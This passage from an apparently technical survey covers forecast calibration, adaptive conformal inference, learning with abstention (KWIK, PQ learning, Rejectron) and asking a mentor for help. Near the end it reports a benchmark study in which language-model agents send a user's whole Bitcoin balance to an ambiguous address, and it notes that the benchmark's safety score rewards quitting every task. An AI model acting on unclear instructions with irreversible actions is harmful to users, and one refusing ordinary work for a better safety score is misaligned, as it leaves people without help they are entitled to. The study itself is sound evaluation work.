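| Achievable since 1998 | T^(2/3) | 0.0100 |
| Achievable since 2026 | T^0.6629 | 0.0095 |
| Unavoidable (2024 bound) | T^0.5439 | 0.0018 |
| Unavoidable (2021 bound) | T^0.528 | 0.0015 |
| Unavoidable (coin tosses) | T^0.5 | 0.0010 |

The best forecaster may have an error anywhere between 0.2 points and 1 point per forecast, which hardly matters to most users.

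The minimax argument proves that a good forecaster exists but doesn't give a practical way to compute its forecasts. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^{2/3-ε}) Error Bound*, gave an algorithm whose error bound has an exponent below 2/3 and whose running time is of order T^(7/2) log T. This is efficient in the theoretical sense, because it is polynomial in T, but a million rounds would take about 10²² steps. Foster and Hart's procedure is a better choice for calibrating real forecasts because it needs only a table of gaps.

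### Treating nearby forecasts as the same

Much of this difficulty comes from counting 49.9% and 50.1% as unrelated forecasts. Smooth calibration error avoids that. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, define it as the largest value that

Σ_t f(p_t) × (y_t − p_t)

can take when f is a function with values between −1 and 1 that never changes faster than its input. Since f must give almost the same weight to 49.9% and 50.1%, errors at one can cancel errors at the other.

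By this measure, a forecaster no longer has to randomise. Against the adversary who always contradicts the forecast, it can stay near 50%, forecasting slightly below after a dry day and slightly above after a rainy one. Each forecast is still badly wrong on its own, but taken together they are about right. Foster and Hart point out that such a forecaster can publish its forecast before the adversary chooses the outcome. This is useful where people react to forecasts, as in markets.

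The best possible rate is also known, and it is on the order of √T. A deterministic algorithm from 2025 stays within a total distance of 2√T + 1 of a perfectly calibrated sequence, which averages 0.2 percentage points per forecast after a million rounds. In November 2026, Ji and Gu showed that no forecaster can do better than order √T, improving the previous lower bound of T^(1/3). They developed some of the proof ideas with the AI model GPT-6 Astra.

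Coin tosses don't prove this bound, because a forecaster can offset past bad luck by adjusting its next forecasts slightly, which adds very little error. Ji and Gu's adversary makes this correction add much more error. When it has rained more than forecast so far, the adversary raises the chance of rain above 50%. To catch up, the forecaster must forecast an even higher chance, so its high forecasts are too high. After too little rain, its low forecasts are too low. If the forecaster doesn't try to catch up, the gap between actual and forecast rain grows to about √T/3, and from then on the adversary repeats the same outcome every day so that the gap can't shrink.

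### Adaptive conformal inference

Feedback can also replace exchangeability in conformal prediction, which outputs sets of answers instead of probabilities. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep the ordinary method but adjust its target after every outcome. If the user wants a miss rate of α, the method builds each set as though the target were α_t, and then updates it:

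α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here err_t is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 if the set contained it, and γ is a step size. A miss lowers α_t, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises α_t a little.

With a target of 10% misses and a step size of 0.05, the first few days might go like this:

| Day | α_t | Coverage the set aims for | Result | Next α_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 90% | Miss | 0.055 |
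| 2 | 0.055 | 94.5% | Miss | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 99% | Hit | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 98.5% | Hit | 0.020 |

A third miss in a row would have lowered α_t to −0.035. When α_t is negative, the method returns every possible answer, which can't miss, until enough hits have raised α_t again.

This rule is the heart of the proof. Because the sets can't miss when α_t is negative and always miss when it is above 1, α_t never leaves the range from −γ to 1 + γ. But α_t has moved by γ times the sum of all the differences α − err_t, so that sum can't grow without limit either. Gibbs and Candès conclude that after T rounds, the share of misses differs from α by at most

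(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT),

with no assumption about where the data come from. In their experiments they start at α_1 = 0.1 and use γ = 0.005, which makes the bound 181/T. The worst case in that bound is a method that is too cautious. In the other direction, the same argument shows that the number of misses can never exceed the target by more than 21. After 1,000 rounds, at most 12.1% of the sets will have missed.

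Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of share prices. The ordinary method clearly failed on four of the twelve stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Coverage of the adaptive sets stayed close to 90% over two-year windows on all twelve.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) builds on the method for safety analysis with world models, which are learned simulations that a machine uses to predict the results of its actions. The method's main weakness is that it adapts slowly. With Gibbs and Candès's step size, it returns every possible answer only after 23 misses in a row. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) finds most existing methods slow to recover after a shift and proposes a faster one. A larger step size would also speed up adaptation, but the sets would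 then swing between too large and too small. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds coverage over shorter periods and adapts to the size of the shift, but only under smoothness conditions.

### Calibrated but ignorant

A forecaster can be calibrated in this way without knowing anything about its subject. In Roth's version of the algorithm, the forecaster receives an input in each round and ignores it. It could assign probabilities to medical diagnoses without reading any patient's file, and the probabilities would still be calibrated in the long run. Foster and Hart suggest calling this "backcasting", because the procedure picks each probability to correct the past record and makes no real prediction about the next outcome. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) concludes that calibration alone can't distinguish an expert from someone with no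 knowledge.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, illustrate this with weather that alternates daily between rain and sunshine. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on every rainy day and 0% on every sunny day. Another gives 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score (the average squared difference between forecast and outcome) of 0 and the second has 0.25. The Brier score is the sum of a squared calibration error and a refinement term, which measures how much outcomes vary among days with the same forecast. Feedback alone can drive the calibration error to zero, but reducing the refinement term takes some knowledge of the weather.

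A forecaster with such knowledge can become calibrated without giving it up. Foster and Hart first replace each of an expert's forecasts with the frequency of rain on the earlier days when the expert said the same thing. If it rained on 40% of the days for which the expert said 70%, the corrected forecast is 40%. In the long run, this lowers the expert's Brier score by at least its calibration part, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. The corrected forecasts may not be calibrated themselves, but a second, randomised procedure achieves the same improvement and guarantees calibration.

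The simple correction helps little with an unfamiliar case, as the tank classifier shows. The classifier has given 1,000 dark photographs a 0% chance of showing a Soviet tank, and all of them showed American ones. When the first Soviet tank is photographed under cloud, the corrected forecast is still 0%. It rises to 1% after ten such tanks and reaches 50% only after 1,000. Even then, the forecast is the same for every dark photograph, whichever tank is in it. Faster methods exist, but they too must make errors before they can adjust to a change.

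The guarantee also allows long runs of errors. An average error of 0.01 over a million rounds adds up to 10,000, which would allow 10,000 consecutive forecasts of 100% that all turned out wrong. Foster and Hart's procedure would lower its forecasts long before then, but the long-run guarantee does not require this.

A sequential forecaster does not detect its own ignorance, at least not in the way the coffee robot needs. The robot has to recognise the vase as unfamiliar before breaking it, but the forecaster treats the vase like everything else and adjusts its predictions only after the vase is broken.

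### What calibrated forecasts are good for

Defenders can reply that people want forecasts to help them make decisions, not to show that the forecaster has self-knowledge. Foster and Hart imagine a traveller who arrives in an unfamiliar city and hears the chance of rain. If forecasters everywhere are calibrated, the traveller can use the same rule in every city for when to carry an umbrella. Without calibration, the traveller would first have to learn how often it rains in that city when the forecast is 70%.

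They also describe a large online retailer whose old sales forecasts were too low, so the purchasing team had learned to order more than forecast. When a more accurate and well-calibrated neural network replaced the old model, the retailer lost money until the team stopped correcting for an error that no longer existed.

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, make this argument exact. They consider someone who picks the best action as if each forecast were the true probability, with payoffs between 0 and 1. This person's loss is how much more they would have earned on average if each forecast had been replaced by the frequency actually observed for it. For any decision problem, the loss is at most twice the calibration error, and it can be much smaller. If the forecasts are 40% and 60% and the observed frequencies are 20% and 80%, the calibration error is 20 percentage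 points, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not loses nothing. Hu and Wu give an algorithm that reduces the average loss to the order of (log T)/√T for all such decision problems at once. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) proves related guarantees for forecasts that are only smoothly calibrated.

This is a good reply for decisions people make repeatedly with moderate stakes, such as ordering stock or carrying umbrellas. But the comparison is only with other ways of using the same forecasts. In the alternating weather, a traveller who hears "50%" every day and loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day should always carry one, losing an average of 0.05 a day. No other use of that forecast would do better, but someone who had noticed the pattern would lose nothing.

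The loss is also an average over the whole sequence. With a calibration error of 0.01, Hu and Wu's bound allows the total loss over a million decisions to reach 20,000 times the largest possible loss from a single decision. A retailer can absorb that if each loss is a few unsold shirts. If a single loss could be catastrophic, the average is of little use, since there may be no later rounds to make up for it.

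All these guarantees also fail when nobody tells the forecaster the right answers. The gaps then stop changing, so the forecaster keeps giving the same probabilities however much the questions change.

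## Answering only when the evidence settles the answer

Providing feedback after every forecast takes a lot of work. A learner can manage with much less feedback if it may output "I don't know" and leave the question to someone who has the answer. It then has to abstain on every question it would otherwise get wrong, without abstaining on nearly all questions.

### Reliable learning

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, set the strictest standard. Their learner takes labelled examples and produces a program that answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The learner is reliable if every "yes" or "no" the program gives is correct, on every possible input. A program that always abstained would meet this condition, so they also require that, with high probability, the program abstain on only a small share of new cases drawn from the same distribution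 as the examples, whatever that distribution is.

This method meets all three parts of the demand for a guarantee on any data, with an error probability of exactly zero, but only if the true rule is on the learner's starting list of candidates. The learner crosses off every candidate that contradicts an example and answers only if all the remaining candidates agree. The true rule is never crossed off, so a unanimous answer must be right.

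Rivest and Sloan give the example of the American tax rule for who counts as a dependant. The full definition may be too complicated to learn at once, so a teacher starts with pieces such as "my child or my parent" and "under 19 or in college", which keeps each list of candidates short. If a taxpayer later asks about an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening relatives have all died, the program can output "I don't know" instead of misclassifying her.

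Kivinen (1992), in *Problems in Computational Learning Theory*, showed that without such a teacher, no finite number of examples is enough to learn rectangles to this standard. Rectangles are rules like "yes if the pulse and the blood pressure are both within certain ranges". If the true rectangle is so small that no example falls inside it, all the examples are labelled "no", but any new point could still lie in a tiny rectangle that avoids them all. The learner must therefore abstain on every new point, even though "no" would almost always be right. However many examples the developers plan to collect, some rectangle is small enough to cause this.

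Kivinen also found that the number of examples needed stays high when they come from a uniform distribution. According to *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019), even relaxed versions of the standard can require exponentially many examples. One solution is to let the learner ask for more than a case's label. *Bounded Memory Active Learning through Enriched Queries* (2021) describes efficient, reliable learners of this kind for some classes.

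### Knowing what it knows

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, applied the same idea to questions that arrive one at a time, in any order. Their KWIK framework works as follows:

1. The environment secretly picks a true rule from a hypothesis class H that the learner knows.
2. In each round, the environment picks an input. It may be hostile.
3. The learner gives an answer or outputs "I don't know".
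4. If the learner abstained, it observes the true answer, possibly with some noise. If it answered, it observes nothing.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every answer in the entire run must be within ε of the truth. The number of abstentions must stay below a fixed bound, however long the run lasts.

For a finite class without noise, Li and colleagues use the rule of answering only when all surviving hypotheses agree. Suppose a freight lift can carry some maximum number of crates between one and eight. That gives eight hypotheses, "at most 1" to "at most 8". Each question is whether the lift can carry a certain load, and an engineer answers whenever the learner abstains. If the true limit is six, a run might go like this:

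| Load | What the surviving hypotheses predict | Output | Engineer's answer | Limits still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Limits 1–2 no, 3–8 yes | I don't know | Yes | 3–8 |
| 8 | Limits 3–7 no, 8 yes | I don't know | No | 3–7 |
| 2 | All yes | Yes | – | 3–7 |
| 5 | Limits 3–4 no, 5–7 yes | I don't know | Yes | 5–7 |
| 4 | All yes | Yes | – | 5–7 |
| 7 | Limits 5–6 no, 7 yes | I don't know | No | 5–6 |
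| 6 | Limit 5 no, 6 yes | I don't know | Yes | 6 |

The learner abstained five times and made no errors, and it will never need to abstain again. It also answered correctly about loads of two and four crates, which it had never seen.

The learner abstains at most seven times, whatever the order of the questions. It abstains only when two surviving hypotheses disagree, and the engineer's answer then eliminates at least one of them. Since the true hypothesis is never eliminated, at most seven of the eight can be. The learner reaches seven abstentions if, for example, the limit is eight and the questions go 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 8. With the same limit, the order 5, 7, 8 leaves only the true hypothesis after three abstentions.

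Infinite hypothesis classes can also be KWIK-learnable. Li and colleagues describe an agent looking for the cheapest route through a network. The cost of each road is a weighted sum of three known features, with unknown weights. The agent has seen that a road with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1. By subtraction, a road with features (0, 1, 1) must cost 2, whatever the weights are, but the cost of a road with features (0, 0, 1) is still undetermined. Ordinary regression might produce weights of 1, 1 and 1, which fit the data. The agent would then keep taking a route that costs 13, because it wrongly estimates that a route costing 12 costs 14. A KWIK learner abstains on the road whose cost is undetermined, then learns that cost. With d features and no noise, it abstains at most d times.

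A KWIK learner's answers can also be probabilities. To estimate the chance that a biased coin lands heads, the learner abstains for (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ) tosses and then outputs the share of heads. With ε and δ both at 0.05, that takes 738 tosses. With 95% probability, a learner that did this for every input in a KWIK-learnable class would be within five percentage points of the true probability every time it answered, so its calibration error over those answers would be at most five points on any test distribution. The two-rule proof doesn't rule this out, because the learner is allowed to abstain.

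This is the closest anyone could hope to get to distribution-independent calibration, but few hypothesis classes allow it with a reasonable number of abstentions. For noisy linear functions of d features, the best bound Li and colleagues give is of order d³/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. With ten features and an error margin ε of 0.05, that is about 160 million abstentions. Arbital notes that KWIK learnability is hard to prove for anything more complicated than a small finite set of hypotheses or a class of linear predictors.

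### Endless abstention and unanimous error

If the lift's limit can be any weight, the hypotheses are intervals on a line, each running from zero to a possible limit. If the learner knows that the lift can carry 500 kg but not 600 kg, a hostile questioner can ask about 550 kg, then about a weight inside the remaining gap, and so on forever. The limit could always be on either side of the new weight, so the learner must abstain every time. Goldwasser and colleagues count intervals among the basic classes that are impossible to learn in this setting. Letting the learner guess would not solve the problem. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) notes that there is no finite bound on errors for this class when the order is hostile.

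Random questions are much easier. If the weights come independently from one fixed distribution, a new weight falls into the gap only if it is the heaviest permitted load or the lightest forbidden one seen so far. The chance of that is at most 2/(n + 1) after n questions, so it is at most 1% after 199. Over a million questions, the learner will abstain fewer than 30 times on average.

A wrong hypothesis class causes a worse problem. Suppose the lift learner has settled on a limit of six crates after seeing only crates of clothing, and is then asked about five crates of lead. It answers "yes" rather than abstaining, and the lift fails, because the true rule depends on weight and all eight hypotheses depend only on the number of crates. Li and colleagues state that the answers need not be accurate when the true rule is outside the class.

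The learner can't discover this mistake, because in KWIK it sees the true answer only when it abstains. With yes-or-no questions, it also can't run out of hypotheses. Whenever it abstains, some of the remaining hypotheses predict "yes" and others "no", so either answer leaves at least one. The remaining hypotheses may eventually all agree on a wrong answer, and the learner will then give that answer every time the question comes up.

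### Allowing a few errors

Forbidding all errors can force a learner to abstain many times on some easy problems. If only one of a million possible codes opens a lock, a learner that always predicts "this code won't work" will be wrong once, while a KWIK learner may have to abstain 999,999 times. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK as the special case in which the penalty is infinite for an error and finite for an abstention.

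In *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010) calculated what a learner gains if it may make k errors. They assumed that it finds out the true answer whether or not it abstains. For k = 1, the learner counts how many surviving hypotheses predict "yes" and how many "no". If the smaller group has fewer than √|H| members, where |H| is the initial number of hypotheses, it gives the majority's answer. Otherwise it abstains.

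Before the first error, each abstention eliminates at least √|H| hypotheses, so there are at most √|H| abstentions. If the learner makes an error, the minority was right, so fewer than √|H| hypotheses remain. The learner then answers only when all remaining hypotheses agree, which adds at most √|H| abstentions. The total is at most 2√|H|, and a slightly better threshold reduces this bound to about √(2|H|).

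With k errors, the bound becomes (k + 1)|H|^(1/(k+1)). For a class of a million hypotheses, it works out as follows:

| Errors allowed | Most abstentions needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 (about 1,400 with the better threshold) |
| 2 | 300 |
| 3 | 126 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 20 | 0 |

A learner that is allowed twenty errors never needs to abstain, because if it always follows the majority of its remaining hypotheses, each error rules out at least half of them.

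This is an excellent trade-off if errors do little harm. But a hostile environment determines which question the learner gets wrong, and an error on that question could be fatal. The method also has to count hypotheses, which is impractical for large classes, although Sayedi and colleagues give faster algorithms for two important classes.

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) proposes a setting between purely random and purely adversarial inputs. Some inputs come from a fixed distribution, and an adversary may insert any number of others but can't falsify the answers. The learner can't tell which inputs were inserted. It is penalized for every error, but it is penalized for abstaining only when the input came from the distribution.

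The number of errors and penalized abstentions depends on the class's VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. For the lift, d is 1, because no weight limit forbids a light load while allowing a heavier one. A learner that knows the distribution of the random inputs can keep the total to order d² log T over T rounds. Edelman and Goel (2026) proved in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that without this knowledge the total must grow like √T for some classes, even when d is 1. For d = 1 and a million rounds, the two totals are about 14 and 1,000, ignoring constants.

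### Asking a mentor

KWIK does not distinguish between trivial and fatal errors. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) allows errors but limits the total chance of irreparable harm. In each round, an agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T rounds.

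Small risks matter much more in a product than in an average. A risk of 0.1% per round leaves only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the difference between the mentor's overall chance of survival and the agent's to approach zero as T grows. The share of rounds in which the agent asks for help must also approach zero. The agent never observes the risks and can learn only from the mentor.

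Their main assumption, which they call local generalization, is that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Let μ(x, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when taking action a in situation x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action there. Then for any two situations x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant. This assumption alone is not enough. Suppose situations are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 sections, and each section has its own correct action, chosen by a coin toss. With L = 1, a wrong action adds a risk of at most 1 in 20,000. An agent that faces a million random situations and asks about only 1,000 of them must guess in at least 9,000 sections. Its chance of survival is then only about 1 in 75,000, while the mentor survives for certain. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the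 worst case, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero will almost certainly cause a catastrophe as T grows.

They therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. This means either that some learner can limit its errors whatever order the inputs arrive in, or that the class has a finite VC dimension and the inputs are too spread out for an adversary to target exact points. The lift with a continuous weight limit meets only the second condition.

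The agent then does the following in each round:

1. With a small fixed probability, ask the mentor, and reduce the weight of every candidate policy that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise, pick a candidate policy at random, favouring those with more weight, and see which action it proposes.
3. Find the nearest recorded situation in which the mentor took that same action. If it is too far away, ask the mentor and record the answer. If it is close enough, take the action.

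The weights limit how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do, and the distance check limits how dangerous each departure can be. Plaut and colleagues prove that, if n numbers describe each situation, the difference in survival is at most of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) log T. The agent asks at most on the order of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) questions, up to a logarithmic factor.

Both requirements are met in the limit, but convergence may be very slow. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound allows an agent with n = 1 to ask in 10% of rounds when T is a million. With n = 10, T would have to be 10⁴² for the bound to fall that low. The result shows that an agent can in principle become self-sufficient without taking unacceptable risks, but not that a robot with a camera could do so in a practical amount of time.

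The distance check is also only as reliable as its measure of distance. If the coffee robot's description of the counter leaves out vases, a counter with a vase looks identical to a familiar empty one, and the robot won't ask for help. Local generalization is false for that description, because an action safe on the empty counter is unsafe on the one with the vase. Plaut and colleagues suggest measuring distance with an out-of-distribution detector, so the guarantee depends on whether the detector detects the differences that matter. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so if the mentor would break the vase, the robot may too.

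### Caution without a mentor

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider an agent that has nobody to ask. It can either do nothing, for a reward of zero, or follow an existing policy that works in familiar situations. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the agent sees the result only if it acts. They assume that similar situations give similar rewards, and measure how unfamiliar a situation is by its distance from a typical one in which acting is beneficial.

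They prove that some caution is necessary, because an agent that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough. But caution isn't always enough, because if every situation is very unfamiliar, the agent would have to act to find out whether acting is always harmless or always ruinous.

Their algorithm sets a trusted region of radius ln T around the typical situation and divides it into small cubes. The agent never acts outside the region, and inside it the agent acts unless earlier results show that acting in that cube is harmful. If the situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the agent's average loss per round relative to the best possible choices shrinks to zero.

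This agent still learns by trial and error, but it limits how much it can lose in each trial. With a million rounds, the radius is about 14, so a single trial can lose roughly 14 times L, where L is again the most that the reward can change per unit of distance. A loss of that size is tolerable over a million rounds, but it could still mean a broken vase. The agent also has to know L in advance. Doing nothing has to be safe too, which is a reasonable assumption for a coffee robot but not for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

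### Telling language models that they may quit

These theorems do not cover language-model agents, which carry out tasks by operating software tools, but developers can tell such agents to stop when they are unsure. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested this instruction in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, using 12 models and 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model simulates the tools. The tasks involve things such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks, and the user means no harm but leaves something important out of the instructions.

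Each model did the tasks under three sets of instructions. The first did not mention quitting. The second told the agent it could quit at any time. The third required it to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely, unless it could take a safe action or gather the information safely. A researcher who did not know the benchmark wrote the third set. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

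In one scenario, the user asked the agent to send an entire Bitcoin balance to the wallet address saved in a note, but the note contained two addresses. With the first set of instructions, the agent assumed the first address was correct and sent the money. With the second set, it noticed the ambiguity but sent the money anyway. With the third set, it stopped and asked which address to use.

On average, merely offering the option to quit raised safety by 0.17 points. The detailed instructions raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The models differed widely, as these results for the detailed instructions show:

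| Model | Safety before | Safety after | Change in helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | −0.02 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | −0.31 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | −0.06 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 1.14 | +0.06 | 19% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.88 | 1.30 | −0.13 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | +0.03 | 0% |

The average helpfulness loss of 0.03 understates the loss for the models that responded most. The six proprietary models gained 0.64 points in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness. The six open-weight models gained only 0.15 in safety and became slightly more helpful, but most of them hardly ever quit.

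This is a good result for developers because adding a paragraph to an agent's instructions takes almost no effort. It is weaker evidence that the models can tell when they lack the knowledge to act. ToolEmu's scenarios are built around hidden risks, and an agent that makes no risky tool call gets the full safety score of 3, even if it quits every task immediately. The helpfulness score partly guards against this, but it started at only about 1 for most models, so quitting could not lower it much. A stricter test would include ordinary, safe tasks and count how often the agents quit those too.

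## Rejecting test cases that the training data cannot settle

A learner needs no feedback if it sees a batch of test cases before answering any. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on labelled lung scans and later receives 20,000 new scans without diagnoses, which may differ from the old ones in any way. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a learner can answer "I don't know" to some of the new scans, get few of the others wrong, and rarely abstain on scans like the old ones. Nobody had previously proved such a guarantee for arbitrary training and test distributions, even for rules as simple as intervals on a line.

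### PQ learning

PQ learning takes its name from the training distribution P and the test distribution Q. The learner receives n inputs from P with their true answers f(x), and n inputs from Q without answers. It returns a classifier h and a selector S, which is the set of inputs that it will answer. Two rates measure how well it does:

- **Error rate on Q:** the probability that an input from Q lies in S and h gets it wrong.
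- **Rejection rate on P:** the probability that a fresh input from P lies outside S.

A learner PQ-learns a hypothesis class if, for every P, every Q and every true rule f in the class, the two rates add up to at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, provided n is large enough. Rejections are limited only on P, because Q may be entirely unfamiliar.

The guarantee limits the average error over Q, which is weaker than limiting the error at each input. The learner may get a single strange scan among 20,000 wrong without violating the guarantee.

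### Why the learner needs to see the test cases

A selector chosen before the test batch arrives cannot reliably keep the error rate low. Suppose a classifier is wrong on one ordinary scan in 1,000, and the selector accepts one of those scans. An adversary who finds that scan can submit it 20,000 times, which makes the error rate 100%. A better selector only makes the search for an accepted error longer. But a learner that sees the batch before choosing what to accept can detect that a kind of scan that was rare in training now fills the whole batch. Seeing the batch can also help when there is no adversary, since Goldwasser and colleagues point out that scans from a new disease might each look normal but be suspicious as a group.

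An example with intervals shows how the batch helps. Suppose a seed germinates at any temperature between two unknown limits. In trials it failed at 5 and 10 °C, germinated at 16, 20 and 24 °C, and failed again at 31 and 36 °C. The lower limit must lie between 10 and 16 °C and the upper one between 24 and 31 °C. A learner that rejects test temperatures in those two gaps and answers everywhere else makes no errors, whatever the test temperatures are.

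The problem is harder if the seed failed in every trial. The true range could then lie in any gap between neighbouring trial temperatures. A selector chosen in advance must accept most of these gaps, or it will reject too many cases from P. An adversary can therefore put both a narrow true range and every test case inside a gap that the selector accepts.

Once the learner sees the test batch, it can reject every gap that contains more than k test cases and answer "no" everywhere else. The true range lies within a single gap, so the learner makes at most k errors. With 10,000 trials, 10,000 test cases and k = 100, it answers at most 1% of the batch wrongly. It also rejects at most 99 gaps, since each of them contains more than 100 test cases. An average gap holds about one ten-thousandth of P, so 99 average gaps would hold about 1% of it, and even the 99 widest would hold 5% or 6%. A smaller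 k would reduce the errors but allow more rejections.

### Rejectron, step by step

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this idea to any class with a finite VC dimension d. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h that makes no errors on the training cases.
2. Among the rules that agree with h on every training case, find the rule c that disagrees with h on the most test cases not yet rejected.
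3. If c and h disagree on more than a share ε of the test batch, reject every input on which they disagree, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use h to answer every input not rejected.

Ordinary training can do the search in step 2. The learner builds an artificial data set that contains each training case n + 1 times with its correct label, and each remaining test case once with the opposite of h's answer. It then looks for the rule with the fewest errors on this set. Disagreeing with h on even one training case would add more errors than disagreeing on every test case could remove, so the best rule agrees with h on all the training cases and disagrees with it on as many test cases as possible.

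The errors are limited because the true rule f, which agrees with h on every training case, is itself a candidate for c. Since f disagrees with h wherever h is wrong, the algorithm could not have stopped if h were wrong on more than a share ε of the accepted test cases.

Each round removes more than a share ε of the batch, so there are at most 1/ε rounds, and no round rejects a training case. A selector made from so few simple rules that rejects none of the n training cases will probably reject few fresh cases from P. Its rejection rate is at most of order d/(nε), ignoring logarithms. A smaller ε means fewer errors but more rejections, so the learner balances the two by setting ε to about √(d/n).

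For the tank classifier, h might sort photographs by brightness. Suppose 2,000 of 20,000 new photographs show Soviet tanks under cloud. A rule that sorts by the shape of the tank fits the training set equally well and disagrees with h on all 2,000. Rejectron would reject them, along with any American tanks in sunshine, without determining which rule is right. If ε is 1% and the batch contains only 20 photographs of Soviet tanks under cloud, the algorithm may accept them all and label them American. It would also fail to reject the 2,000 if its class contained no rule based on shape.

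### How much data it takes

Intervals have d = 2. With n = 20,000, √(d/n) is 0.01, while d/n, the rate for ordinary learning without shift, is 0.0001. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms. With those included and a 5% chance of failure, the theorem allows Rejectron to reject up to 9.4% of cases from P and to get up to 19% of cases from Q wrong. Reducing the bound on rejections to 1% would take about 2.5 million labelled cases and as many unlabelled ones.

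No algorithm can improve on the square root for every class. A raffle with 160,000 tickets, two of which win, illustrates the proof. The learner knows that both winning numbers are 566 or lower. It sees the results for 20,000 tickets drawn at random from the whole raffle, with replacement, and these include only about one in eight of the low numbers. All the test tickets have low numbers. If the learner rejects the roughly 500 low numbers it has not seen, it rejects 0.3% of all tickets. If it answers "lost" for them instead, it is wrong about nearly two of the 566, again 0.3%. For any mixture of the two policies, the rejection and error rates add up to the same total, about 30 times d/n. More unlabelled test tickets would not help, because the learner already knows which numbers they can have.

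A different way of counting avoids this limit. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, charge the learner 1 for each error and a smaller fixed price α for each abstention on the test batch. Their learner chooses its abstentions to minimise the worst total it could face under any rule that fits the training data. They prove that its average loss per test case is at most

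α × TV(P, Q) + 2d log₂(3n)/n.

TV(P, Q) is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they do not overlap. With d = 2 and n = 20,000, the second term is about 0.3%. In the raffle, P and Q hardly overlap, so the bound allows the learner to abstain on nearly every test ticket. Kalai and Kanade show that their guarantee implies one much like that of PQ learning, but that the converse is false. Their guarantee limits only the expected loss. A bound that holds with high probability needs an extra term of order α/√n.

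### How often it rejects the new cases

The total variation distance also limits how often a PQ learner rejects cases from Q:

rejection rate on Q ≤ rejection rate on P + TV(P, Q).

This bound can be very loose. When the share of questions from group A falls from 50% to 10%, the distance is 0.4, so the bound allows a learner that rejects 1% of the old questions to reject up to 41% of the new ones. Goldwasser and colleagues show that for inputs whose probability has grown by a factor of at most Λ, the rejection rate is at most Λ times the rate on P. Here no question has become more than 1.8 times as common, so the learner rejects at most 1.8% of the new questions. It can reject many cases only if they were very rare or absent in training.

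### Handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version on images of eight lower-case letters, with 7,000 training images of each. They used two test sets, and half of each was ordinary lower-case letters. The other half of the first set was capitals. For the other half of the second set, an adversary took one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 near-copies of it by slightly changing a single pixel.

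The simplified method trains a second classifier to tell training images from test images and rejects those that look most like test images. With a suitable threshold, it had both a low rejection rate on ordinary letters and a low error rate on each test set. For comparison, the researchers ran SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to reject but never sees the test images:

| Test images | SelectiveNet's rejection rate | SelectiveNet's error rate |
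|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lower-case letters | 21.1% | 0.02% |
| Half capitals | 45.9% | 0.8% |
| Half near-copies of errors | 24.0% | 76.8% |

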